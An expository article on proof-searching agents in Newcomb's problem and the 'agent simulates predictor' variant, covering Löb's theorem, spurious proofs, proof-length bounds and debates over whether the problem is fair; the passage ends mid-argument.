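# Proof-length bounds for agents that can simulate their predictor in Newcomb's problem

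## Newcomb's problem for an agent that searches for proofs

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory about a choice that someone else has already predicted. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a small box that holds $1,000 and a large box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent cannot see inside the large box, and may take either that box alone or both boxes. Before the choice, a predictor studied the agent and put $1,000,000 in the large box if it concluded that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, it left the box empty. The two possible predictions and two possible choices give four possible payoffs.

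| | Predictor filled the large box | Predictor left it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the large box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Yet if the predictor is accurate, agents that take one box get $1,000,000 and agents that take both get $1,000. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes because the choice can no longer change their contents. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) object in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this theory neglects logical constraints. Two runs of the same deterministic program cannot give different outputs, even though neither run causes the other, and a predictor that knows the agent's program can exploit this fact.

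Work that began around 2009, mostly on the web forum LessWrong, takes this thought literally by treating the agent, the predictor and the payoff as computer programs. The question of what the agent should do then becomes a question of what it can prove, which depends on how long a proof it will consider. This limit matters most in a version of the problem called agent simulates predictor (ASP), where the agent can compute the prediction before it chooses.

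### The world program

The framing comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent knows its own source code and must choose an output. The world is a program that runs this code as a subroutine, and the consequences of an output are its effects on the rest of that program. Dai added that the choice also affects programs that call different code instead, if that code always gives the same output as the agent's. He did not specify how the agent works out these consequences, leaving that to a "mathematical intuition subroutine".

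Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, filled that gap with a search for formal proofs. His version of Newcomb's problem, with the programs renamed, is short:

```
def U():
    large = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    small = 1000 if A() == 2 else 0
    return large + small
```

The agent is a program, A(), that returns 1 if it takes only the large box and 2 if it takes both. The world is a program, U(), that returns the agent's payoff in dollars. Neither program takes any input, so each has exactly one output. The agent has the source code of both programs, with access to its own code through a standard programming technique called quining.

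The first line of this code predicts the agent's action by calling A() itself, so the prediction is always right and only two of the four payoffs can occur. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010) separates the predictor from the agent. In its variant, the first line calls another program, P(), which has the same output as A() but need not resemble it. The agent can then compute all four payoffs from the code of U(), but it must also prove that P() and A() agree. Without that proof, it can conclude from "A()=1" only that the payoff is $1,000,000 or $0.

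### The agent and its proofs

Slepnev's agent works inside a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. It lists all proofs up to a maximum length M and keeps those whose last line has the form "A()=a implies U()=u", for any action a and payoff u. It then picks the statement with the largest u and returns the corresponding a. If it finds no such statement, it needs a default. In the discussion under his post, Slepnev suggested a random action or zero.

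On the world program above, the search turns up two easy proofs. The first concerns taking one box:

1. Assume A()=1.
2. The first line of U() sets *large* to 1,000,000 when A()=1, so *large* = 1,000,000.
3. Since 1 ≠ 2, the second line sets *small* to 0.
4. U() returns the sum, so U() = 1,000,000.
5. Therefore A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000.

The second concerns taking both:

1. Assume A()=2.
2. Since 2 ≠ 1, the first line of U() sets *large* to 0.
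3. The second line sets *small* to 1,000.
4. U() returns the sum, so U() = 1,000.
5. Therefore A()=2 implies U()=1,000.

Both proofs use only the two places where U() calls A(), without relying on A()'s code. They are intended proofs, meaning that they follow the way the problem is meant to work. The agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1.

This account has a gap. In logic, "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X, the antecedent, is false. The agent returns 1, so "A()=2" is false and "A()=2 implies U()=5,000,000" is true. If the search found a proof of that statement, the agent would take both boxes.

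### Why the false antecedents do no harm here

Two properties of formal systems, consistency and soundness, close the gap. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Arithmetic with the extra axiom 1 = 2 is inconsistent, since arithmetic already proves 1 ≠ 2. An inconsistent system proves every statement, because anything follows from a contradiction. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. For example, if a program always returns 2, the statement that it returns 1 is false, so a sound system has no proof of that statement at any length, and a search for one fails however long it runs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to show that a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates will never cooperate with one that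 always defects. Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" gives a system that is still consistent but proves a false statement.

Suppose that the agent's system is sound and that M is large enough for the agent to find the first of the two proofs. Let u\* be the largest payoff the agent finds and a\* the corresponding action. The agent returns a\*, so "A()=a\*" is true. The agent has also proved "A()=a\* implies U()=u\*", which is true because the system is sound, so U()=u\*. The value of u\* is at least 1,000,000, because the agent found a statement with that payoff. U() returns only 1,000 when A()=2, so a\* is 1 and the agent takes one box.

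Slepnev argues that the winning statement must be correct because the agent makes its antecedent true by acting on it. The $5,000,000 statement is true but has no proof within the bound. If it had one, the agent would have taken both boxes and received $1,000, which would have made the statement false.

The same reasoning limits what the agent can prove about its own action. Suppose its proof system had a proof of "A()=1" somewhat shorter than M. A few more lines would prove A()≠2, and then "A()=2 implies U()=5,000,000". The agent would then take both boxes, making "A()=1" false. A sound system therefore has no proof of "A()=1" shorter than M, except perhaps one so close to M that the extra lines would exceed the bound.

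An agent that has found both intended proofs still cannot simply infer its own choice. As readers noted in the comments on Slepnev's post, to infer "A()=1" the agent would have to rule out finding a further proof with a higher payoff, which it can do only if it can assume that its own system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A bounded version of the claim, covering only proofs up to length M, is provable, but the length of its proof then matters.

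### Proof length, search cost and proof by simulation

Here, as in the work of Duclaux and colleagues, the length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. A proof-length bound is the maximum length that a search considers.

Checking whether a string of symbols is a valid proof takes little computation, but finding a proof by going through all strings takes far more. An alphabet of c symbols gives c^M strings of length M, so each additional symbol of length multiplies the work by c. With 20 symbols and a length bound of 100, the search has more than 10^130 strings to examine, and a fully formal version of the five-line proofs above, with the programs coded as numbers, would need far more than 100 symbols. Slepnev conceded that the scheme is impractical. Theorists work out what such agents do by reasoning about the search without running it.

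A proof by simulation shows what a program returns by listing the states of its run in order and citing the fixed rule that takes each state to the next. For a program that starts at 1 and doubles three times, the proof is little more than the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8. Every program that halts has such a proof. If the run takes t steps and no state needs more than w symbols, the proof's length is roughly t times w.

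There is also a proof by simulation that A()=1. It consists of a record of the agent's entire search. Since that search examines on the order of c^M strings, the record is far longer than M, and the agent cannot find it within its own bound. An observer with a large enough bound could find the proof and learn the agent's choice.

A proof of a search's outcome can sometimes be shorter than a simulation of the search. When a search succeeds, a system like Peano arithmetic can verify the proof it found, of length k, with a further proof whose length is only polynomial in k. A failed search leaves no such proof to verify, and Duclaux and colleagues use a small program to show that a proof of the failure can be longer than the search's own length bound. Let B() search up to length k for a proof of "B()=2", returning 1 if it finds one and 2 if it does not. A proof within k would make B() return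 1 and so would prove a falsehood, which soundness rules out. The search therefore fails and B() returns 2. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within its own length bound, there would be a proof of "B()=2" within k symbols, and B() would have found it.

The extra length a certificate needs is not known in general. The relevant test case is the statement that no proof of length at most n ends in a contradiction. The system can prove this for each particular n by a finite check. Results by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák show that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε above zero. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, whether about n symbols are enough is an open question for their system. Comparing two searchers' length bounds is therefore not enough to determine whether one can prove that the other's search fails.

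### Löb's theorem

So far the argument has concerned statements whose truth we can settle without asking whether they are provable, but some statements about programs that search for proofs are different. Let L() search for a proof of "L()=1" and return 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. Either output looks possible at first sight, because L() returns 1 if the proof exists, and the only reason for the proof to exist is that L() returns 1.

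Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that L() returns 1. The theorem states that if a system proves "if X is provable then X", then it proves X. Here X is "L()=1". The system can prove from the code that if X has a proof, L() finds it and returns 1, which makes X true. By the theorem, X is therefore provable, so L() returns 1. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announces a primer on the theorem, says the theorem appears often in this literature because it captures the basic self-reference involved when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

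Löb's theorem sets no limit on proof length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends it to reasoners with limited resources. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the statement X may depend on the bound k. If the system proves, for all k above some value, that a proof of X within k symbols would imply X, then X has a proof within k symbols for all k above some further threshold. So L() with a bounded search also returns 1 if the bound is large enough.

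### Spurious proofs

Because of Löb's theorem, a conditional with a false antecedent can lead an agent to make the worse choice. Consider an agent that can take either a $5 bill, written A()=5, or a $10 bill, written A()=10. The world program U() returns the value of the bill taken. Let P be the statement "A()=5 implies U()=5, and A()=10 implies U()=0". The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of P, since P gives the $5 a higher payoff than the $10. Otherwise it takes the $10.

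1. Suppose that P has a proof. Then the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The world program returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. "A()=10" is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Hence, if P is provable, P is true. The system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves this.
5. By Löb's theorem the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out this argument and calls the proof spurious. A spurious proof is a valid proof of a statement "A()=a implies U()=u" that is true only because the agent does not do a. The proof system remains sound. The agent proves that taking the $10 implies getting nothing, so it leaves the $10, which makes the implication true.

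Slepnev's 2010 agent would take the $10 here. It goes through the whole list and acts on the highest payoff, and "A()=10 implies U()=10" has a short intended proof from the code of the world program, so the argument that made it take one box also makes it take the $10. The agent in the example fails because its rule responds to P and ignores the intended proof. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger for updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Dai's proposal. In Slepnev's example, a malicious proof searcher gives the agent a valid but spurious proof, which the agent verifies and acts on. A reader of the LessWrong version, *a model of udt with a malicious proof searcher*, pointed out that the trick requires a searcher that rejects natural arguments and accepts only spurious ones, and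 an agent that acts on whatever the searcher finds. Löb's theorem then makes the searcher's preferred conclusion provable.

Checking for truth would not have helped. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post describes a world that pays 1,000 if A()=1 and 5 otherwise, and an adviser who asserts that A()=1 implies a payoff of 1 and that A()=2 implies a payoff of 5. An agent that trusts the adviser chooses 2 and receives 5, which makes both assertions true.

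Spurious statements can also overstate a payoff. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, the options are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program under study always returns Low. It is easy to prove that the program does not return Med, and "it returns Med implies a payoff of 3" follows immediately. Someone ranking the program's options by proof search could therefore conclude that Med is the best. When the agent itself runs the search, an overstated payoff is self-defeating, as with the $5,000,000 above, whereas an understated one can be self-fulfilling. The LessWrong entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* uses the term only for understated payoffs. Under one proposed remedy, the diagonal rule, the agent immediately takes any action that it proves it will not take.

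Limiting proof length does not necessarily rule out spurious proofs either. *Embedded Agency* points out that spurious proofs can be short and do not get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. Intended proofs often do, because they have to follow what the world program does. A bound that is more than long enough for the four-line world program of Newcomb's problem may, in a more complicated world, exclude the intended proof but still allow a spurious one.

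## The 2011 formulation: the agent searches longer than the predictor

In Slepnev's 2010 world program, the predictor calls A(), and in Nesov's variant it runs a program that the agent can prove equivalent to A(). In both cases, the agent can infer something about the large box by assuming "A()=1". This inference fails if the predictor's computation is short enough for the agent to run in full, because the agent can then work out what is in the box without assuming anything about its own choice.

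### Drescher's informal problem

Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* discusses a transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, posed the "agent simulates predictor" problem in April 2010 on a small mailing list about decision theory. In May 2011, Slepnev published it on LessWrong in *Example decision theory problem* and added a formal version.

Drescher's predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and of how much computing power the agent has, without running the agent's code. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor step by step, so it learns the prediction before it chooses and assigns it probability 1. A statement with probability 1 keeps that probability whatever else one assumes, so the agent expects the same prediction whether it supposes that it takes one box or both. Taking both pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.

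The predictor can follow this argument without simulating anything, because the argument is the same whichever prediction the agent finds. The predictor therefore concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the large box empty. The prediction and the agent's simulation of it are both correct, and the agent gets $1,000. If the predictor could see that an agent with a different decision theory would take only the large box, that agent would get $1,000,000.

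Drescher credited Wei Dai and others with earlier cases of the same difficulty in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An answer to Chris Leong's 2019 LessWrong question, *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, traces the problem to a bargaining game. A human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise both receive nothing. The human does not know the details of UDT but has heard that it predicts people very well, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this, and its best reply is 1. The human can't safely demand more than 9, because if the human wrote 10, the agent would receive nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write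 0.

The human in this game is in the same position as the predictor in Drescher's problem. Neither can simulate the stronger player, but each can reason in general terms that the stronger player will work out their move and then reply in its own best interest. This reasoning is enough to determine their move, which puts the stronger player at a disadvantage.

### The formal version

Slepnev's formal agent is the 2010 agent with proof-length bound M. The predictor generates all proofs up to length N, which is much smaller than M, and fills the boxes according to any proof it finds about the agent's action. The predictor also has one axiom that the agent lacks, the consistency of the agent's proof system.

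The post does not specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a later post that credits the formal model to Slepnev, has the predictor leave the large box empty in that case. With this default added, the programs are:

```
def P():
    search all proofs up to length N
    return 1 if one of them proves "A()=1", else 2

def U():
    large = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
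    small = 1000 if A() == 2 else 0
    return large + small
```

Let X stand for the amount in the large box, either $1,000,000 or $0. The outcome follows in seven steps:

1. P() examines finitely many strings and halts. M is large enough for a proof by simulation of this run, so the agent proves which value P() returns, and therefore what X is.
2. From the code of U(), the agent then proves "A()=1 implies U()=X" and "A()=2 implies U()=X+1,000".
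3. The predictor knows how large M is, so it can prove that the agent will find two statements of this form. It does not need to know X.
4. Suppose that the agent nevertheless returns 1. By its own rule, it must have found another statement, "A()=1 implies U()=u", with u at least X+1,000.
5. Since A() returns 1, the agent's system also has a proof by simulation of "A()=1". This proof may be far longer than M, but it exists. Combined with the statements in steps 2 and 4, it yields both U()=X and U()=u, which is a contradiction.
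6. The predictor's extra axiom says that the agent's system proves no contradiction. The predictor concludes that A()=2.
7. The large box stays empty, so X is 0. The agent proves payoffs of $0 for one box and $1,000 for both, takes both and gets $1,000.

Steps 3 to 6 must fit within N symbols, which is too few to write out either program's search. The predictor can instead prove a general theorem that every halting program has a proof by simulation, with a limit on the length of that proof, and then apply the theorem to its own code. The limit takes little space to write down, even if it is a very large number. For example, 10^100 has 101 digits but can be written in six characters.

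An observer who assumes that the agent's system is sound can reach the same conclusion more quickly. In ASP the agent has proved a statement with a payoff of X+1,000, and only taking both boxes can give that much. In the 2010 problem, only taking one box could give the best proven payoff, so the same rule, with the same argument for its reliability, led to the opposite choice.

### How large M must be

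A toy predictor shows what "much smaller" means. Suppose proofs use an alphabet of 10 symbols and N is 6, which is too short for any real proof but keeps the numbers small. The predictor then has 10 + 10² + … + 10⁶ = 1,111,110 strings to examine. If checking each string takes 100 steps and writing down one state of the run takes 50 symbols, the full record has 1,111,110 × 100 × 50 symbols, or about 5.6 billion. Raising N by 1 makes the record about ten times as long, if each string still adds the same amount to it.

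| Predictor's bound N | Strings to examine | Steps in the predictor's run | Symbols in the agent's proof by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1 million | 111 million | 5.6 billion |
| 7 | 11 million | 1.1 billion | 56 billion |
| 10 | 11 billion | 1.1 trillion | 56 trillion |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10^100 | 1.1 × 10^102 | 5.6 × 10^103 |

The last column gives a lower bound on M, leaving out the few lines that derive the two payoffs. M may need to be larger. According to a comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a computer that has run for t steps may have filled about t cells of memory, and the obvious proof copies out the memory at every step. The proof would then need on the order of t² symbols, or a little over 10^16 for N = 6. If the predictor clears its workspace after each string, the proof length stays close to the figure in the last column.

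M therefore has to be exponentially larger than N. The agent's running time is even larger, because the agent examines every string up to length M. For the toy predictor with N = 6, the agent examines more than 10^(5.6 billion) strings.

The agent cannot easily prove that P() returns 2 without the full record of the predictor's search. P() returns 2 only if no string up to length N proves "A()=1", so the agent has to establish that a search failed, and a failed search leaves no short proof to check. The agent could quickly check the predictor's proof of "A()=2", which is at most N symbols long, but it has no axiom saying that the predictor's system cannot also prove "A()=1". Several of the proposed remedies rely on this need for the full record, and the simplest caps M so that the record does not fit.

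### The step that costs the agent $999,000

The agent goes wrong in step 2, when it uses the simulated prediction in both of its conditionals. In the 2010 problem, assuming "A()=1" implies that the large box contains $1,000,000, and assuming "A()=2" implies that it is empty. In ASP the agent has already proved what P() returns, so the box's contents are the same under both assumptions. The agent therefore compares only two payoffs that share the same prediction, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whichever prediction that is. It takes both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, even though its method was meant to respect the logical link between choice and prediction.

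Every inference in that step is valid, and the agent correctly concludes that P() returns 2. But the calculation leaves out why P() returns 2. The predictor derived that result from two facts about the agent: it takes the action with the best proven payoff, and its search is long enough to simulate P(). If A() were instead a one-line program that returns 1, the same predictor would prove "A()=1" by a short simulation and fill the box, and the program would receive $1,000,000.

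The agent's proof of "A()=1 implies U()=0" fits the definition of a spurious proof, since the statement is true because P() returns 2, and P() returns 2 because the agent does not take one box. But the proof lacks the usual warning sign of a spurious proof, because it follows the predictor's run line by line, as an intended proof would, and never relies on the premise that the agent will not take one box.

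A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* worries about the resulting asymmetry, in which the agent's system proves that one-boxing implies $0 but not that it implies $1,000,000. If the system proved both, the conflict would at least show that something was wrong with the conditional, and if it proved neither, the agent would have no misleading number to act on.

Learning the verdict does no harm unless the agent acts on it. One reader of *Example decision theory problem* asked what would happen if the agent also proved that using any proof longer than N leads to a payoff of only $1,000. The reply was that the agent could prove this but could not respond to it, because its rule uses only statements of the form "A()=a implies U()=u", and a theorem about which proofs are worth using does not have that form. An agent that found the verdict and then ignored it could succeed,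 provided the predictor could prove it would. Writing a program that takes one box in this problem is trivial, but Slepnev and his readers wanted a general decision procedure that would do so without special instructions.

### Does the problem contradict itself?

Some readers doubted that the problem made sense. One commenter on *Example decision theory problem* argued that the problem assumes both that the predictor is right and that it is not. The commenter's reason was that we work out what the predictor does by assuming that it foresees the agent's choice, but work out what the agent does by assuming that the predictor would do the same whatever the agent chose.

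The reply was that the predictor is correct throughout, and the reader who had raised the objection withdrew it as confused. The two assumptions do not conflict, because the second describes how the agent evaluates its options. In the formal version, P() examines proofs about A() without running it, and A() examines proofs about P() in the same way. Both searches are finite, so both programs halt. Both return 2, and no statement in the description is false.

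An agent that tries to defy the predictor does not produce a contradiction either. Suppose A() runs P() and then does the opposite, taking both boxes if P() returns 1 and one box if P() returns 2. If the predictor proved "A()=1", it would return 1 and the agent would take both boxes, making the proved statement false. A sound predictor therefore finds no such proof and leaves the large box empty, and the agent takes only that box and gets nothing. Drescher had dealt with the same kind of agent in his transparent-box problem, where the predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing $1,000,000 in the large box, and fills it only if the simulated agent takes one box. An agent that takes both boxes on seeing a full box, and one box on seeing an empty one, finds an empty box and takes it. As Drescher noted, this breaks none of his rules, because an empty box is not a prediction of what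 the agent will do on seeing it.

The complaint that the problem is underspecified has more merit. A reader pointed out that the 2011 post gives no outcome for a predictor that finds no proof either way, and claimed that this happens when the agent simulates the predictor. The claim is wrong for Slepnev's version, where the extra axiom lets the predictor find a proof. Without that axiom, the outcome of a failed search matters. The agent takes both boxes whatever it learns about P(), so it gets $1,000 if a failed search leaves the box empty and $1,001,000 if a failed search fills it.

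Another reader called the extra axiom an unfair advantage, since the agent cannot have a matching one. If each system had an axiom saying that the other was consistent, both would be inconsistent. The agent's system could prove that if it were itself inconsistent, the predictor's system could verify the contradiction, which would conflict with the predictor's axiom and make that system inconsistent too. Since the agent's axiom rules this out, the agent's system would have proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent system of this kind can do. The same argument applies to the predictor's system. The asymmetry is therefore unavoidable if either side is to trust the other in this way, although other versions of the problem give the stronger axioms to the agent. Removing the predictor's axiom would not help the agent while the default is an empty box. The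 agent's lack of trust does partially defend its choice, since the reader who objected to the asymmetry also noted that taking both boxes is arguably right for an agent whose system cannot establish that the predictor's is consistent.

### The predictor as a rock

A deeper dispute is whether the prediction depends on the agent at all. One participant in the early discussions argued that the predictor might as well be a rock, because its verdict does not depend on the agent's decision. On this view, the agent loses only because the person stating the problem has argued, from outside it, that the rock must be one that predicts the agent will take both boxes. Drescher conceded that the verdict does not depend on the decision in the sense of dependence that UDT then used. But he thought it was still an open question whether that sense is the right one for making decisions, and that UDT's own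 answer could not settle it.

A reply written 13 years later rejected the comparison with a rock. The predictor reasons that the agent will simulate it, take the result as given, and then prefer both boxes whatever the result was. In the formal version, P() derives this conclusion from the code of A(), so nobody has to stipulate it.

The sceptic also argued that each agent program faces its own decision problem, with a full box in one and an empty box in another, so one program's better result doesn't show what another program should do. This argument has some force if the program is already written and the box is already empty, because the program can no longer get the $1,000,000 that the one-line program gets. The argument is much weaker for someone deciding which program to write. That person faces a single problem, in which the choice of program determines what the predictor does, and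 Slepnev's 2010 agent is a poor choice.

### Is the problem fair?

In his 2019 question, Leong raised a different objection, that ASP may not be a fair problem. No decision procedure can do well on every problem, because someone can always devise a problem that punishes a given procedure. The paper that introduced functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, gives the example of a problem that pays only agents that choose the first option in alphabetical order. It argues that Newcomb's problem is fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent chooses, not on how it chooses. Leong accepted this defence for Newcomb's problem but doubted that it covers ASP, where the predictor can foresee the choice only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough.

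The results for different programs facing the same P() support his claim. The program in the second row of the table below bases its choice on a digit of π that happens to be even but is too far out for the predictor to determine within N.

| Program | Large box | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 1 at once | Full | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Returns 1 if the remote digit is even, otherwise 2 | Empty | One box | $0 |
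| Does the opposite of P()'s verdict | Empty | One box | $0 |
| Takes the best payoff proven within M | Empty | Both boxes | $1,000 |

Three of these programs make the same choice but only one receives anything, so ASP is unfair by the test that functional decision theory applies to Newcomb's problem. In 2011, a commenter on *Example decision theory problem* made a similar complaint, arguing that a predictor should be allowed to respond to an agent's strategy (the decision it makes on each possible observation) but not to the decision theory that produced the strategy. On that view, the problem is ill-posed.

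Replies to Leong mostly questioned the test. One respondent proposed calling a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real problem, and offered the number-writing game as a simplified case of bargaining. Leong answered that real problems can be unfair too, because in some games being too rational gives the other players a reason to eliminate you. He was asking whether ASP belongs to a class of problems in which one procedure could always get the best result. The respondent saw no use in a class that leaves out ASP, since ASP did not look impossible to solve. Leong suspected that doing well on it would mean doing badly on other problems. The respondent disagreed, arguing that if one theory handles problems like ASP and another handles the rest, a third could identify the type of problem and apply the appropriate theory.

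An agent using this combined theory would identify the type of problem as part of its program, so the predictor would have to be able to prove, within N, that the agent will classify the problem as ASP and then take one box. If the classification needs a long computation, the agent could end up like the program that consults a digit of π.

Another respondent had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT and found them essentially equivalent: games in which a single player moves through a tree of choices, programs that can consult an oracle about whether other programs halt, and formulas of provability logic, the logic of what a formal system can prove. ASP does not translate into any of them. In provability logic, for example, formulas can express whether a proof exists but not how long it is, so they cannot represent the difference between M and N. The respondent agreed with Leong that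 ASP does not seem fair in spirit, but had not found a satisfactory class of fair problems made up of ordinary programs and left the question open.

A more favourable answer considers a long series of ASP problems. Each round comes with far more computing power than the last, so the agent and the predictor both know what happened in all the earlier rounds. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them by learning from patterns, often long before a proof is available. If an agent keeps taking one box, the predictor eventually learns to expect this, whatever the agent's code looks like. The agent's payoff then depends only on its policy, and the problem looks fair again. But this predictor learns from a record of choices, while the predictor in Slepnev's version proves things about code. Slepnev's version has one round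 and no record, and two programs that make the same choice can still receive different payoffs.

Even so, the predictor in ASP is less arbitrary than a rule that pays only for alphabetical choices. A payoff-maximising agent can satisfy that rule only by giving up maximising. P() fills the box for every program that it can prove, within N symbols, will take one box, however that program computes its choice. A payoff-maximising agent could in principle be one of these programs, if its reasoning for taking one box were short enough for P() to verify and the rest of its search did not overturn that reasoning.

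## A fixed cap on the agent's proof length

The agent in ASP gets only $1,000 because its proof search is long enough to include a full record of the predictor's run. The simplest remedy is to lower M, the limit on the agent's proof length, until that record no longer fits. The agent's axioms and its rule for comparing payoffs stay the same.

### Three ranges for the bound

If M is very low, the agent cannot prove any payoff, so it takes its default action. *A model of UDT without proof limits* observes that a proof about the world program is likely to be longer than that program's source code, because a proof must at least state what it proves. If the default is to take one box and the predictor can prove this, the agent gets $1,000,000, but only by luck, since it would also take the default in a problem where the default is the worse action.

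If M is very high, the agent can prove the payoffs and also simulate the predictor, which is the losing case that Slepnev described in 2011. The remedy aims at the range between, where M is long enough for the intended proof but too short for the simulation. To take one box there, the agent has to prove the following:

1. U() puts $1,000,000 in the large box if P() returns 1.
2. P() returns 1 if the predictor's system has a proof of "A()=1" with at most N symbols.
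3. If A()=1, the predictor's system has such a proof.
4. Therefore A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the code. Step 3 is a claim about what the predictor can prove, and lowering M does not guarantee it. The agent can prove step 3 if the record of its entire search would fit within N symbols, because that record proves whatever the agent does. Like Slepnev's predictor, the agent can rely on a general limit on the length of such a record without producing the record itself. It then compares that limit with N.

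The agent's search must also not prove a better payoff for taking both boxes. Suppose the agent has proved step 4 but takes both boxes. It must then have found a proof that both boxes pay at least $1,000,000. If its system is sound, the large box is full, so the predictor has proved "A()=1" about an agent that returns 2, which a sound predictor cannot do. The agent therefore takes one box, the predictor finds the record of its search, and the payoff is $1,000,000.

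The agent reaches this result without working out what both boxes would pay. To prove that they pay $1,000, it would have to trust the predictor's axioms, and a cap gives it no reason to. Slepnev's rule doesn't need that figure because it compares only the payoffs the agent has found, but it does need step 3. Soares and Fallenstein warn that a proof-based agent can identify the best policy only if there is a proof that the policy leads to a good outcome, and that such proofs may well not exist when other agents are searching for proofs about what the agent will do.

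### How low the cap must be

The record of the agent's search is exponentially longer than M, so this method works only if N is exponentially larger than M. With the toy figures used earlier, a search up to length M has a record of about 5.6 × 10^(M+3) symbols. Suppose the intended proof takes 9,000 symbols and N is 10^10,000, which takes only eight characters to write in the predictor's code. Any M from 9,000 to 9,996 is then large enough to include the proof and small enough for the record to fit within N. More realistic figures would lower the upper limit only slightly.

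| Agent's bound M | What the agent can prove | What the predictor can prove | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9,000 | No payoff | The default action, by simulation | $1,000,000 if the default is one box, $1,000 if it is both |
| 9,000 to 9,996 | One box pays $1,000,000 | A()=1, by simulation | $1,000,000 |
| Above 9,996, but too short to simulate the predictor | Step 3 no longer follows from simulation | A()=1 only if it has a shorter proof | At most $1,000 once M is long enough to check a proof of N symbols |
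| Long enough to simulate the predictor | Both payoffs, with the large box empty | A()=2 | $1,000 |

The third row covers most of the range in which the agent cannot simulate the predictor. A full record of the predictor's search would have more than 10^N symbols, but the agent does not need that record to learn that the large box is full. If the predictor has found a proof of "A()=1", the agent can check it with a proof whose length is only polynomial in N. An agent with room for this check would learn that both boxes pay $1,001,000 and take both, which would make "A()=1" false. A sound predictor therefore leaves the large box empty for every such agent, even when M is too short for a full simulation.

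For many predictors, no cap works this way, because even the shortest useful search in the example takes about 5.6 × 10^9,003 symbols to record, and a predictor with a smaller N cannot write that out. In ASP as Slepnev stated it, N is much smaller than M. A cap low enough for this method reverses this, so the predictor can simulate the agent, but the agent can no longer simulate the predictor.

### Proofs that use their own length

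Somebody has to write a fixed cap into the agent. The reader who had asked Slepnev about an agent that proves long proofs are worth only $1,000 wondered whether the agent could find the limit itself, if a proof could use its own length as a premise. An action's payoff would then depend on the length of the proof the agent relied on. The reader argued that both the agent and the predictor could prove that relying on a proof longer than N earns $1,000 or nothing, so the agent would choose a shorter proof that earns $1,000,000. He added that he had no idea whether this was correct.

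Slepnev's agent still cannot act on such a conclusion. It searches every string up to M regardless of what it finds, so it cannot avoid finding a long proof. It then compares every payoff on its list, so it cannot ignore a proof it has found. Slepnev said he would like a decision theory that avoided or ignored such proofs automatically when the situation called for it, but his formal version did not.

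If the rule were changed so that the agent discarded all proofs longer than N, the agent would act as if M equaled N. Its designer would not need to know N in advance, because the agent would have read N from the predictor's code. But the record of a search up to length N is far longer than N, so the predictor could not prove "A()=1" by writing out the search. It would need a shorter proof, which would also have to show that the agent discards proofs longer than N.

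The premise about long proofs is also too broad. A counterexample is a program that searches for a proof of the predictor's verdict, takes one box if it finds a proof of either verdict, and takes both boxes if it finds none. If M is large enough, this program relies on a proof much longer than N. Yet the predictor can show in a few lines that such a proof exists within M, because any halting program's output can be proved by simulating the program. Since the agent takes one box whichever verdict it finds, the predictor proves "A()=1" and fills the box, so relying on a long proof is harmless here.

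### A short self-referential proof

Another reader, crediting Nesov with the idea, thought that Slepnev's agent might solve ASP without any change if it could find a short proof that refers to itself. In the reader's sketch, the large box is full exactly when a proof shorter than N shows that taking one box gives the highest payoff. The agent always takes the action with the highest proven payoff, so the best available outcome is to take one box when the large box is full. The reader then appealed to Löb's theorem to obtain the proof.

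To apply the bounded form of Löb's theorem, the system would first have to prove that if "A()=1" has a proof within N, then A()=1. But when the predictor finds such a proof, an agent with a large M checks it, learns that the box is full, and takes both boxes. If the system had a short enough proof of this conditional, the theorem would give a proof of "A()=1" within N, and the agent would make that statement false.

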